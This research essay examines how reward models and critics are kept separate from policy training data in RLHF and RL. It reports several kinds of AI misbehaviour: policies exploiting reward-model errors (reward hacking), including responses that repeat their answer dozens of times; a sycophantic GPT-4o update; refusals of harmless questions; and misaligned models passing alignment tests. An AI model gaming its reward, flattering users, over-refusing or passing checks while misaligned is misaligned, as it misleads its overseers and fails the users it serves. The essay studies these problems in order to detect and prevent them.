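The leave-one-out method used the same number of responses but took the other response's reward as the baseline. POISE's lead of 1.6 to 1.7 points over it therefore comes from predicting the reward instead. POISE's lead over PPO is below one point on both models, and Choi and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so that lead could be due to chance.

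Their ablation is more informative about independence. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics alone, with the same total number of responses in each update, and measured average accuracy on seven sets of competition problems:

| What the baseline is predicted from | Responses per prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's hidden states only | 1 | 47.5% |
| The prompt and the response being scored | 1 | 40.7% |
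| The prompt and a second response | 2 | 50.1% |

Using the response's own states instead of the second response's lowered the policy's accuracy by 9.4 points. That comparison also changes the number of responses per prompt, but this should have helped the version with one response, because it could train on twice as many different prompts. The two versions with one response make a cleaner comparison. Giving the regression more information, which probably improved its predictions, reduced the policy's accuracy by 6.8 points. A drop that large is unlikely to be an accident of training, even though the runs weren't repeated. With only one response per prompt, the regression presumably also had to learn from that response's own reward, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reading the response from the effect of learning its reward.

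### Cross-fitted labels for a robot policy

*PAVE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies cross-fitting to the critic of a robot policy, citing the 2016 paper on double/debiased machine learning. The critic is used to label recorded behaviour instead of supplying a baseline. It scores each recorded attempt, or episode, in chunks of 20 actions. For each task, the top 30% of chunks get a positive label and the rest get a negative one. The policy trains on all the chunks, with the label as an extra input. When the policy runs, it always receives the positive label, so it should imitate the better chunks.

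The critic predicts how well the rest of an episode will go, counting a small penalty for each action and a large one for failure. A chunk's score is the prediction after it minus the prediction before it, minus the penalties for its actions. If a chunk raises the prediction from −0.50 to −0.40 and its actions' penalties total 0.02, it scores 0.08.

If a critic memorized every episode's outcome, its scores would be useless. Its predictions would be right from the first frame, so they would change only by the penalty for the actions already taken. Every chunk would then score zero, whether the robot had grasped the cup or dropped it. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues train two critics, each on half of the episodes, and use each to label the other half.

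They compared this with other ways of dividing the data. LIBERO-Plus and RoboTwin Random are sets of simulated manipulation tasks with altered conditions such as lighting and camera position. The table gives average success over five training runs and the standard deviation between runs:

| Critics' training data | Updates per critic | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| All episodes (in-sample labels) | 8,000 | 84.8 ± 1.1% | 43.4 ± 1.7% |
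| Two folds | 8,000 | 87.0 ± 0.7% | 45.2 ± 0.7% |
| Five folds | 8,000 | 84.7 ± 0.8% | 43.3 ± 1.5% |
| Two folds, equal total updates | 4,000 | 84.1 ± 0.8% | 42.7 ± 1.3% |

Two-fold labels beat in-sample labels by 2.2 points on LIBERO-Plus (nearly four standard errors) and by 1.8 points on RoboTwin Random (about two). The LIBERO-Plus gain is therefore probably more than noise between training runs, while the RoboTwin gain is borderline.

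But the other rows make it hard to attribute either gain to keeping the data separate. With five folds, there is still no critic that trains on the episodes it scores, and each critic has more data to learn from than with two folds, but the policy did no better than with in-sample labels. The two-fold version also uses twice as many critic updates in total as the in-sample version, and the gain disappeared when Zhao and colleagues equalized the totals.

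The two-fold version is also the default configuration, and other changes to the default lowered success by about as much. Labelling the top 20% or 40% of chunks as positive, instead of the top 30%, lowered success on LIBERO-Plus by 2.8 and 2.5 points respectively. Part of the gain may therefore come from settings that happened to suit the default, or from an unusually good set of default runs.

Zhao and colleagues do not claim that cross-fitting always raises success. They justify it partly by the critics' accuracy on a separate set of episodes that none of the critics had trained on. The average error in predicted return, on a scale from −1 to 0, was 0.048 for the two-fold critics and 0.054 for the in-sample critic. This is puzzling because the in-sample critic had learned from twice as much data as either two-fold critic, so it should have been at least as accurate. The paper gives no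 spread for these errors, so chance may explain the difference.

The choice of critic changed the labels. The overlap between the in-sample and two-fold sets of positive chunks was 0.760, measured as the number of chunks in both sets divided by the number in either. Since the sets are about the same size, roughly 14% of the chunks in one were missing from the other. The overlap between the five-fold and two-fold sets was 0.880, which means about 6% were missing. The five-fold labels were thus much closer to the two-fold labels than the in-sample labels were, but the five-fold policy performed like the in-sample policy. If cross-fitting had improved the policy by correcting the labels, the five-fold policy should have kept most of the gain.

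### Critics given the reference answer

A critic can use the correct answer to a mathematics problem without biasing the gradient, because the answer depends on the prompt and not on what the policy writes. Venkatraman and colleagues call a critic with this access privileged. Its input may also include other responses to the same prompt and their rewards, but not the rest of the response it is scoring, that response's reward or a checker's comments on it.

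Four experiments compared privileged critics with ordinary ones, using policies of 4 billion parameters and two or three training runs per setting. The privileged critics led to higher rewards in all four. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the critic was given the solved grid and did not have to work out whether a half-filled one could be completed. On a task about predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, the critic was given three other responses and their rewards instead of the answer. The ordinary critic did slightly worse on this task than a simple group mean, while the privileged critic did better than both.

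Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found a case where a better critic had a drawback. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least sometimes. They kept the set small so that a sound training method should reach nearly 100% reward. Over 1,500 steps of 1,024 responses each, the model attempted each problem about a thousand times.

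When the critic received the reference answers, it predicted rewards more accurately, and the policy's training reward rose faster. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a competition that was not in the training set, also rose faster at first, but it peaked earlier and then began to fall. The policy trained with a critic that did not receive the answers kept improving or held steady for longer.

The baseline condition held here, since the prompts fixed the reference answers. The condition guarantees an unbiased gradient for the reward on the training problems, but after a thousand attempts at each one, a policy can keep raising that reward by learning things that don't help on other problems. The more accurate critic probably just brought the policy to that point sooner. On a larger set of about 40,300 problems, the reference answers improved both the training reward and accuracy on AIME 2025.

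In another experiment, a judge graded open-ended responses against a list of criteria for each prompt. Giving the critic the same criteria made its predictions more accurate but did not improve the policy. Qi and colleagues suggest this may be because the task was fairly simple.

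## Preference data split between two reward models

The critics above predicted rewards that mostly came from a more reliable source, such as a check against the correct answer. In RLHF, the reward comes from a model fitted to human comparisons, and if that model overrates some kind of response, training makes the policy produce more of it. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tried to measure how much reward a policy gains from such mistakes. They split their comparisons in half and fitted separate reward models to the two halves.

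### Anthropic's training and test models

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) started from about 140,000 comparisons in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers had chatted with language models and, at each turn, picked the more helpful of two responses, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour.

The training model, a reward model fitted to the first half of the data, provided the reward for training the policy. The test models, fitted to the second half, only scored the policy's responses as training went on. Policies and reward models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the last. In one experiment, every policy trained against the 52-billion-parameter training model. In the other, each policy trained against a training model of its own size. All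 seven test models scored every policy, which gave 49 sets of scores per experiment.

Bai and colleagues subtracted each reward model's average score on the same held-out set of several thousand samples so that they could compare scores across models. This gives the models a common zero but not a common scale, and the larger test models separated good policies from bad ones more sharply.

Early in training, the two scores were close. With the largest reward models, they remained close until about 150,000 training samples, after which the test model's score fell below the training model's. Bai and colleagues conclude that reward models become easier to exploit as the policy's score rises, and that larger ones are more robust. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model.

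The policies in this experiment wrote at most 32 tokens per response, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model was very small (β = 0.001). The 150,000 figure is therefore a poor guide to when the scores would diverge in a current training run, where responses can be thousands of tokens long.

### What the gap measures

Imagine repeating the whole process many times, each time fitting a reward model of the same size to a fresh set of comparisons from the same people. For any given response, the average error of all these models is the common error, C. Each model also has an error of its own, a for the training model and b for the test model. If T is the response's true quality, the two scores are:

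training score = T + C + a

test score = T + C + b

training score − test score = a − b

T and C cancel, so the gap contains only the models' own errors, a and b. The test model had no influence on the policy, so b averages zero over possible test models, whatever the policy writes. Out-of-fold errors in a regression are trustworthy for the same reason. The training model's own error, a, does not average zero, because training favoured responses with a high a. The expected gap is therefore the part of the policy's score that comes from the training model's own errors.

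Suppose the training model's score has risen by 3 points since the start and the test model's by 2. All of these cases fit:

| Change in true quality | Change in common error | Change in training model's own error | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| +0.5 | +1.5 | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| −1 | +3 | +1 | +3 | +2 |

In the last row, the policy is worse than it was at the start, yet both reward models give it high scores. The close agreement early in training doesn't rule out this problem, since a policy could exploit the error the models share from the first update onward.

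Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive because the two models "may exhibit correlated robustness failures." Their account of the data suggests possible causes. Crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work, and a random split puts that preference in both halves. At one stage about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of the data. All the reward models had also gone through the same earlier training, which included comparisons drawn from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia.

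The harmlessness data is the clearest candidate for a flaw that both halves of a split would share. Because crowdworkers picked the more harmful response, the models learned what to avoid but rarely learned what an excellent answer to a delicate question looks like. Earlier in the project, many policies had responded to any sign of displeasure by recommending therapy.

A reward model of different origin can catch such an error. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports experiments on HH-RLHF, the published version of Anthropic's comparisons. When harmlessness had a high weight, policies refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a second reward model not used in training penalized them.

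Comparing models of different sizes also helps somewhat. If a small training model and a 52-billion-parameter test model disagree, the gap can include errors that all small models make, but it leaves out anything both models learned from the same crowdworkers.

Something similar happened in a commercial product, GPT-4o. OpenAI released an update on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it three days later because the model endorsed almost anything a user wrote. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* recounts that the reward included a model fitted to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on the usual benchmarks, and users in trials preferred it, though some expert testers felt something was off. A test model fitted to a held-out half of the ratings would probably have scored the update highly too, because users themselves had rewarded flattery.

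### Memorized comparisons or chance

The training model's error has more than one source, and the experiment does not separate them. Bai and colleagues took the policy's prompts from the training split of the comparison data and removed the responses. The training model had therefore already learned which of two responses a person preferred for those prompts, and may have overrated responses that resembled the preferred one. But two reward models can also disagree because their halves happened to contain different examples, or because of chance in training, such as the order of the examples.

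A control could tell these apart. A developer would fit two models to the first half with the examples in a different order, A and A′, fit a third model, B, to the second half, and train the policy against A alone:

- A's score minus A′'s score measures the contribution of chance in a single training run, since both models learned from the same comparisons.
- A′'s score minus B's score measures the contribution of the particular comparisons in the first half.

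Training another policy on prompts found in neither half would complete the test. If the difference between A′ and B disappeared, memorized prompts had caused it, whereas if it remained, the reward model trained on the first half had learned slightly different preferences. Bai and colleagues report no such control, but they trained each reward model for only one pass through the data, so memorization may have been slight.

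Crowdworkers provided a more expensive check on the final models by comparing snapshots of the policy from different points in training. The reward model had predicted a considerably larger improvement than the crowdworkers saw. A good part of the discrepancy arose because the reward model had scored single responses added to existing dialogues, while the crowdworkers talked to the policy from the beginning. When the reward model scored the crowdworkers' own conversations, its predictions came much closer to their choices.

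### A gold reward model in place of people

Having people judge thousands of policy snapshots costs too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then trained the policy against one of the smaller models and treated the gold model's score as the true score.

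The small model's score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to it using d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

gold score under best-of-n sampling = d(α − βd)

gold score under reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n sampling means generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and β shrinks as the reward model grows. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. Choosing from more than that makes the chosen response worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

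The gap between a small reward model and the gold score is more informative than the gap between two reward models trained on separate halves of the data. The gold score is correct by construction, so a mistake that every small reward model makes still shows up as a difference from it. The design leaves out errors in the labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that real reward models may be substantially correlated, so the synthetic results might not carry over.

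Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to distribution shift. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for instance, a reward model might keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Independent random noise in the reward model's score could not cause the fall if the noise and true quality were both normally distributed. Suppose the noise had a quarter of the variance of true quality. A response scoring 2.5 points above average would then have an expected true quality 2 points above average. The score would exaggerate the improvement, but responses with higher scores would still be better on average.

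The experiments also showed little sign that memorization mattered. Training a reward model for four passes instead of one left the gold score unchanged, while a single pass through four times as much data improved it substantially. But the labels contained no noise, because the response with the higher gold score was always labeled as preferred, so a reward model that memorized them would have memorized only correct labels.

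### Reward models that overfit after one pass

Memorizing noisy labels is harmful. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) illustrate this with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first response with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. Under the standard formula, the third response has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, a reward model fitted until it matches the data perfectly will score the third response above the first by an unlimited margin. A policy trained hard enough against this model will choose the third response every time.

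The example generalizes to a theorem. For any number of comparisons above 500, there is a problem with three responses in which, with a probability of at least 9%, the reward model's error on new comparisons is as large as one likes. The 9% comes from the rare pair appearing exactly once, which has a probability of about 37%, and the wrong response then winning, which happens 27% of the time. Together these give a probability of nearly 10%. A corollary is that the resulting policy loses at least one point of true reward, also with a probability of at least 9%.

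In this example, the policy learns only from the reward model's scores, so keeping the human labels away from it would change nothing. A test model fitted to separate comparisons would probably reveal the error, because its data would give no basis for scoring the third response higher, but the policy would still have learned the wrong thing. The remedy is to collect more comparisons of the rare pair or to use a reward model that gives less weight to a single comparison.

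Stopping training early is a crude way to trust it less. Zhu and colleagues prove that after one step of training from equal scores, each response's score depends on its wins minus its losses. In the example, the first response would typically have 731 wins and 270 losses, a margin of 461. The third would have a margin of only 1 after its lucky win, so the first stays well ahead.

Their own method allows more passes through the data. After each pass, it replaces every label with a weighted average of that label and the reward model's current prediction. With the weight they used for language models, a label of 1 and a prediction of 0.6 give a new label of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The model learns from common comparisons first, and the labels on rare ones drift towards 0.5 before it has learned much from them.

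Zhu and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's data, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and smaller ones of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The ordinary reward models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data. For policy training, they used the version of each model with the lowest error on held-out data. The true reward still fell within a few thousand steps, so stopping at the best point was evidently not enough to prevent overoptimization. With the smoothed labels, the true reward kept rising. Zhu and colleagues attribute the overoptimization to random variation in the preference data, but they acknowledge that bias may also play a part. Smoothing would not correct a preference that all the labels share.

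*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) still reports stopping reward-model training after two passes, to avoid brittle rewards.

### Held-out data and changing policies

Later work gives reasons to trust good accuracy on held-out comparisons less. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points to the distribution shift that policy training causes. *ECHO* (2026) reports on 17 runs that trained policies on preference data. The better a policy was at ranking held-out pairs of responses, the less often a public reward model preferred that policy's responses to those of the model it started from.

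Even a frozen overseer can fail in the same way. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes using a frozen critic as the reward. In one version, the policy almost stopped finishing its responses, and the critic became less reliable because it had never learned from responses like these. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) treats a response as unfamiliar when reward models fitted to different data splits disagree widely on its score.

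Splitting data between the reward model and the policy is fairly common. The experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) used 33,135 samples for the reward model and another 8,284 for policy training. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes a three-way split, with 20% of the data for initial tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for the policy. Neither paper compares its split with using the same data for both the reward model and the policy.

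Full cross-fitting would go further by training a separate reward model on each half of the data and using each one to score the policy's responses to prompts from the other half. As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have trained a language model this way. The closest is the work of Zhao and colleagues on cross-fitted critics, whose robot policy was built on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) cross-fits reward models to evaluate language models, not to train them.

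Rotation would probably achieve less here than in a regression. In the wage example, the workers' data stay the same whatever the nuisance model predicts, but a policy changes in response to its overseer. Over thousands of updates against a reward model's scores, the policy can learn which kinds of response the reward model overrates and produce them on any prompt, including prompts the reward model was never trained on. Rotation would stop a reward model from using a memorized human choice to score a prompt, but the policy could still learn the quirks of both reward models, and neither half of the data would then be left for testing.

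### Selecting models instead of training them

A held-out overseer is therefore most useful when the developer does not train the policy against it. The developer can still use it to help choose which policy to keep, and a calculation shows why this differs from training against it.

Suppose 10% of the models a developer trains turn out aligned, meaning they pursue the goals the developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Another 90 pass from the 900 misaligned models. If the developer trains models until one passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. Getting a pass takes between five and six attempts on average.

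Now suppose the developer makes passing the test part of the training objective. If a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass, training will probably produce that change before it makes the model aligned. Nearly every model then passes, but still only about 10% are aligned.

The 50% figure depends on generous assumptions. If only 1% of models are aligned and the test passes them just twice as often as misaligned ones, selecting the models that pass raises the aligned share to only 2%. The attempts also have to be independent, since a developer whose ideas all share one flaw could try them all and never produce an aligned model. A second test of the same accuracy would raise the share from 50% to 90% if its errors were independent of the first test's, but it would add nothing if the same misaligned models fooled both. Two reward models fitted to separate halves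 of one dataset probably fall in between.

Selection can also become a strong form of optimization. Best-of-n sampling only selects among outputs, yet Gao and colleagues found that it too lowered the gold score when n was large. Accepting the first model that passes is much weaker optimization than keeping the highest scorer out of thousands. If one misaligned model in 1,000 scored above every aligned one, a developer who accepted the first model to pass would rarely select such a model, but one who kept the best of 5,000 almost certainly would.

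Using the test model to choose among a few snapshots of a policy biases its scores little by comparison. Suppose a developer uses it to pick the best of 20 equally good snapshots, and its errors in the snapshots' average scores are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The winner's score will be about 0.19 points too high on average. The bias would usually be smaller in practice because snapshots from a single run resemble one another. Scoring the winner with a third reward model, fitted to comparisons that neither of the others used, would remove the bias.

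## Reward models trained on the policy's own prompts and outputs

Splitting the comparisons between reward models protects against memorized labels but not against distribution shift. As the policy moves toward a new kind of response, a reward model that wasn't trained on such responses has to extrapolate to score them.

Suppose the true quality of an answer that is L hundred words long is 4L − L²/2. Quality rises from 3.5 at 100 words to 6 at 200, peaks at 8 at 400, and falls back to 3.5 at 700. If all the labelled answers have between 100 and 200 words, a reward model could reasonably learn that each extra 100 words adds 2.5 points. It would then give a 700-word answer 18.5 points, and training would push the policy towards answers of that length. Two reward models fitted to separate halves of the comparisons would agree on that score. A few labels on 700-word answers would correct the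 mistake, but the policy must already write such answers before they can be labelled.

### Lineage and training data in RewardBench 2

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how useful it is in practice. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick out one good response from four. They also used 113 reward models for best-of-n sampling, with 16 answers to each question. Benchmark scores predicted these results well, with a correlation of 0.87.

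It was a much poorer guide to PPO training. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. Its training prompts came from the Tulu preference data. Some of the reward models also started from Tulu models, and others from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version of the same base model. The reward models were trained on the Tulu preference data, a collection called Skywork, or both.

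Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, three of which they had deliberately spoiled by reversing the labels. These are the averages for the other 14:

| Reward model started from | Preference data | Number of reward models | Benchmark | Best-of-n | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu | 6 | 57.4 | 51.6 | 60.1 |
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 3 | 67.1 | 52.6 | 60.0 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 2 | 66.2 | 49.6 | 57.8 |
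| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 1 | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 2 | 72.4 | 56.1 | 55.2 |

The policy scored 54.1 before PPO, so the Tulu reward models trained on Tulu data improved it by about six points. The two Llama reward models trained on both datasets had the highest averages on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling, but improved the policy by only about one point.

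With the preference data held fixed, starting the reward model from Llama instead of Tulu lowered its score by 3.7 points when it was trained on Tulu data and by almost five when it was trained on both datasets. With a Tulu starting point, replacing the Tulu data with Skywork data lowered the score by 2.3 points. Adding Skywork data to the Tulu data didn't lower the score, so the drop came from the missing Tulu data and not from anything harmful in Skywork. The experiment didn't include a Llama reward model trained only on Skywork data, so it can't show whether the two drops would add up.

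Some of these averages come from one or two reward models. Two Tulu reward models with the same data and settings produced policies 0.8 points apart, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The drop in score with a Llama starting point is well above that. The drop from missing Tulu data is less certain, since the two Skywork policies scored 57.0 and 58.5 and the weakest policy in the first row scored 59.5.

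The 2.3-point difference also can't be attributed to unfamiliar prompts alone. The Tulu data included responses from the policy itself and contained 270,000 comparisons, while Skywork's contained 80,000. The Skywork reward models also did worse in best-of-n sampling, so they may have been worse at judging this policy's answers from the start.

The Llama reward models are more puzzling, because they were the best at choosing among the starting policy's answers but the worst at training it. Unlike choosing among answers, PPO changes the policy, so the Llama reward models may have scored its early responses accurately and its later ones poorly, but Malik and colleagues did not check their accuracy on the later responses. Alternatively, the Llama scores may have had a narrower spread, which would make them weak relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Lowering the penalty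 from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the performance gap, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

Since Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same base model, sharing pretraining with the policy was evidently not enough. The successful reward models also shared the policy's later fine-tuning. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

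The same experiment gives weak evidence about memorization. Any reward model trained on the Tulu data had already learned which responses to prefer on the prompts the policy then trained on. Two of these reward models were trained at the same high learning rate, one for a single pass through the data and the other for three. The extra passes lowered the benchmark score from 55.6 to 49.8 and the best-of-n score from 51.5 to 48.0, which looks like overfitting. The score after PPO fell only from 60.7 to 60.2. However, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, so these figures would not show whether a policy got worse later in training.

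### Prompts the reward model has already seen

An earlier study, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), varied the policy's prompts while keeping the reward model the same. The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One of their reward models, also with 13 billion parameters, was trained only on UltraFeedback, a general collection of AI-generated preference data. With this reward model, the policy did worse on GSM8K after training on mathematics prompts than after training on UltraFeedback prompts, even though the mathematics prompts were closer to the test.

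Reward models with 70 billion parameters performed better on unfamiliar prompts. With prompts from GSM8K's training set, the policy's best result was 62%, up from 46% before PPO. Training on a larger set of UltraFeedback prompts gave at most 58%. Unfamiliar prompts are therefore a problem mainly when the reward model generalizes poorly. With a stronger reward model, prompts that suit the task can improve the result.

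Ivison and colleagues also replaced some of the UltraFeedback prompts in a general training run with mathematics and coding prompts. Average performance across 11 benchmarks fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models. In a later run with a Llama 3 policy, the average fell from 65.8 to 58.9, mostly because the reasoning score dropped from 60.8 to 40.6. The new prompts differed in subject matter as well as in how familiar they were to the reward model. Ivison and colleagues think the smaller declines occurred because UltraFeedback was already varied and the new mixture took training away from other tasks.

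Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Deductive Reasoning with Step Signals in RLHF*, come closer to isolating familiarity, because their old and new prompts were the same kind of logic puzzle. A program generated the puzzles from rules of deduction, using made-up nouns so that a model could not rely on general knowledge. Li and colleagues then varied which puzzles the policy trained on, alongside the usual UltraFeedback prompts:

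| Puzzles used for PPO | Correct on new puzzles | Average on five other logic benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 6,587 that the reward model had learned from | 69.8% | 49.1% |
| 6,587 drawn from a pool of 20,000 | 67.6% | 47.8% |
| All 20,000 | 75.9% | 42.3% |

The familiar puzzles gave slightly better results than the random draw. The full effect could be larger than the table suggests, because the pool of 20,000 included the familiar puzzles and they made up about a third of the random draw. There may also be no effect. With 2,000 test puzzles and one training run per row, the 2.2-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors, and the random draw gave better results on three of the five other benchmarks.

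Li and colleagues suggest that the reward model scores responses more accurately on prompts it has trained on. This is plausible here because the labels followed rules of logic and probably contained few mistakes, so memorizing them would have done little harm. With noisy human labels, having trained on the same prompts could be a disadvantage.

In the last row, about two thirds of the puzzles were new to the reward model, yet the policy's accuracy on the test puzzles rose by six points. The reward model could evidently score new puzzles of a familiar kind well enough for the policy to learn from them. The policy's scores on the other benchmarks fell, probably because logic puzzles now made up a larger share of training.

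There is weaker evidence from Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, who use no human preferences. They fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers and then use this reward for further training:

reward = log-probability under the fine-tuned model − log-probability under the pretrained model

A response earns a high reward if fine-tuning made it more likely, and the policy starts from the same fine-tuned weights. PPO always used prompts from UltraFeedback, while the fine-tuning data varied. When the fine-tuning data was designed to include no UltraFeedback prompts, PPO raised Mistral 7B's average score by 2.5 points. The gain was 3.0 points after extra fine-tuning on answers to 9,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and 1.9 points when a further 40,000 examples from other sources diluted the overlap.

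We would expect this order if overlap helped, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it does. But the differences are about a point or less, and each change to the fine-tuning data also changed the policy that PPO started from. The first result shows that the reward can work on prompts outside the fine-tuning data.

### Fresh labels on the policy's responses

A reward model trained on a prompt can still misjudge the policy's answer to it, because the policy's answers change during training. Early data collected by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had few comparisons between two very good responses, so their reward models were least reliable on the kind of responses the policies were learning to produce. To address this, the team collected new comparisons from its latest policies roughly every week, then trained a new reward model and a new policy.

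Bai and colleagues compared two datasets of equal size to check that the benefit did not come just from having more data. One contained only the original comparisons, and the other included some from later policies. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the newer data, so the improvement came from which responses people had labelled.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* simulates four rounds of the same process. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the reward models had 70 million, and the gold reward model that supplied the labels had 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, the gold model compared the answers, and a new reward model was trained on the comparisons. The policy was then reset to its original weights and trained against the new reward model.

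The experiment compared three ways of choosing data for the new reward model:

- use only the latest 1,000 comparisons
- draw a sample of constant size from all the rounds
- pool everything collected so far

All three methods did much better than a single round. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, but in the fourth round it stayed positive with every method. The result from using only the latest comparisons supports Anthropic's finding that fresh labels are more useful than old ones, because that method keeps the number of labels constant.

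Pooling worked best, but by the fourth round it used four times as many comparisons as the other methods. Its advantage may come from having more data as well as from keeping examples of earlier behaviour. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. Resetting the policy each round also helped. Without a reset, a policy that had learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover under a better one.

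The models were small and the gold model's labels were consistent, so the three-round figure may not apply to larger systems trained on human labels.

### A frozen critic as the reward

Collecting labels every round is expensive, so it matters how long an overseer stays reliable after the labels stop. *Unlocking the Critic* tests this with a critic trained on about 563,000 of a policy's own answers to mathematics problems, each marked right or wrong by an automatic checker. The critic was frozen at step 800 of that training run, then used as the reward for training the policy again from step 700. It had already learned from 100 steps of responses beyond the policy's new starting point.

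The main version adjusted the critic's score for response length and converted it to a pass or a fail. After 300 steps, the policy averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, up from 40.0%. A policy trained with the checker reached 41.8%. The frozen critic came close to matching the checker, but both gains were so small that the comparison could show little difference between them.

The critic remained good at ranking responses as the policy changed, but its pass mark became too lenient. At the start, it passed 0.5 to 1 percentage points more answers than the checker, and by step 300 the excess was about five points. Using the checker for a random half of the answers limited the excess to 1.3 points. A small supply of fresh labels might be enough to keep resetting the pass mark.

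A version without a pass mark used the length-adjusted score itself as the reward. Accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 21.2% to a peak of 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak of the policy trained with the checker. Accuracy then fell to 16.2%. By the end, 97% of training responses hit the length limit, and a typical response stated its answer 68 times, compared with fewer than two at the start.

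The critic's overall accuracy gave little warning. It scored a correct response above a wrong one about 97% of the time early in this run and 93% of the time near the end. But that measure includes comparisons between easy and hard problems, while training the policy requires a reward that distinguishes good and bad answers to the same problem. With a pass mark, a response that already passes gains nothing from a higher score, so training gave the policy less incentive to inflate it.

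*Unlocking the Critic* describes no split between the problems used to train the critic and those later used to train the policy. The critic's training drew problems about 70,000 times from a set of roughly 17,000, so a typical problem would have appeared about four times. From only the first 256 tokens of a response, the critic could already predict well whether the answer would be right, but it was close to chance at comparing different attempts at the same problem. Its predictions therefore mostly reflected how hard each problem was. This could come partly from a general ability to judge difficulty and partly from memory of particular problems. Testing the critic on new problems would distinguish the two.

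### Sharing a distribution without sharing examples

There is good evidence that familiarity with the policy's prompts and responses helps a reward model, particularly when the reward model shares the policy's fine-tuning and learns from its recent responses. But a reward model can be familiar with a kind of prompt and response without having learned the label for any prompt it scores. For example, it can learn from the policy's answers to 10,000 customer questions and then score the policy's answers to 10,000 different questions.

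This separation is easy when prompts are plentiful. The developer collects labels on one set of prompts and trains the policy on another set from the same source. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* took the two sets from different parts of one dataset, and fresh labels still helped. The developer can train the reward model on every label and needs only a supply of unlabelled prompts in addition.

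Cross-fitting is more useful when good prompts are scarce, such as questions that experts have to write. With 20,000 prompts, a two-fold scheme would work as follows:

1. Divide the prompts at random into halves A and B, keeping near-duplicates together.
2. Have the current policy write two responses to every prompt, and ask people to compare them.
3. Start two reward models from the policy's own fine-tuned checkpoint. Fit one to the comparisons from A and the other to those from B.
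4. Train the policy on all the prompts. Use the model fitted on B to score responses to the prompts in A, and the model fitted on A for those in B.
5. Collect new comparisons as the policy changes and refit both models, leaving every prompt in its original half.

Both reward models share the policy's lineage and are trained on its recent responses, but neither scores a prompt whose label it was trained on. If the reward models kept their old weights when prompts move between halves in step 5, they could end up scoring prompts whose labels they had already been trained on.

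The main drawback is that each reward model learns from half the labels. Malik and colleagues found that using only part of either preference dataset made their reward models worse, and pooling more comparisons helped in the iterated experiment. Doubling the labels would restore the original amount for each model. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per comparison, this would cost at least $20,000 more in the first round.

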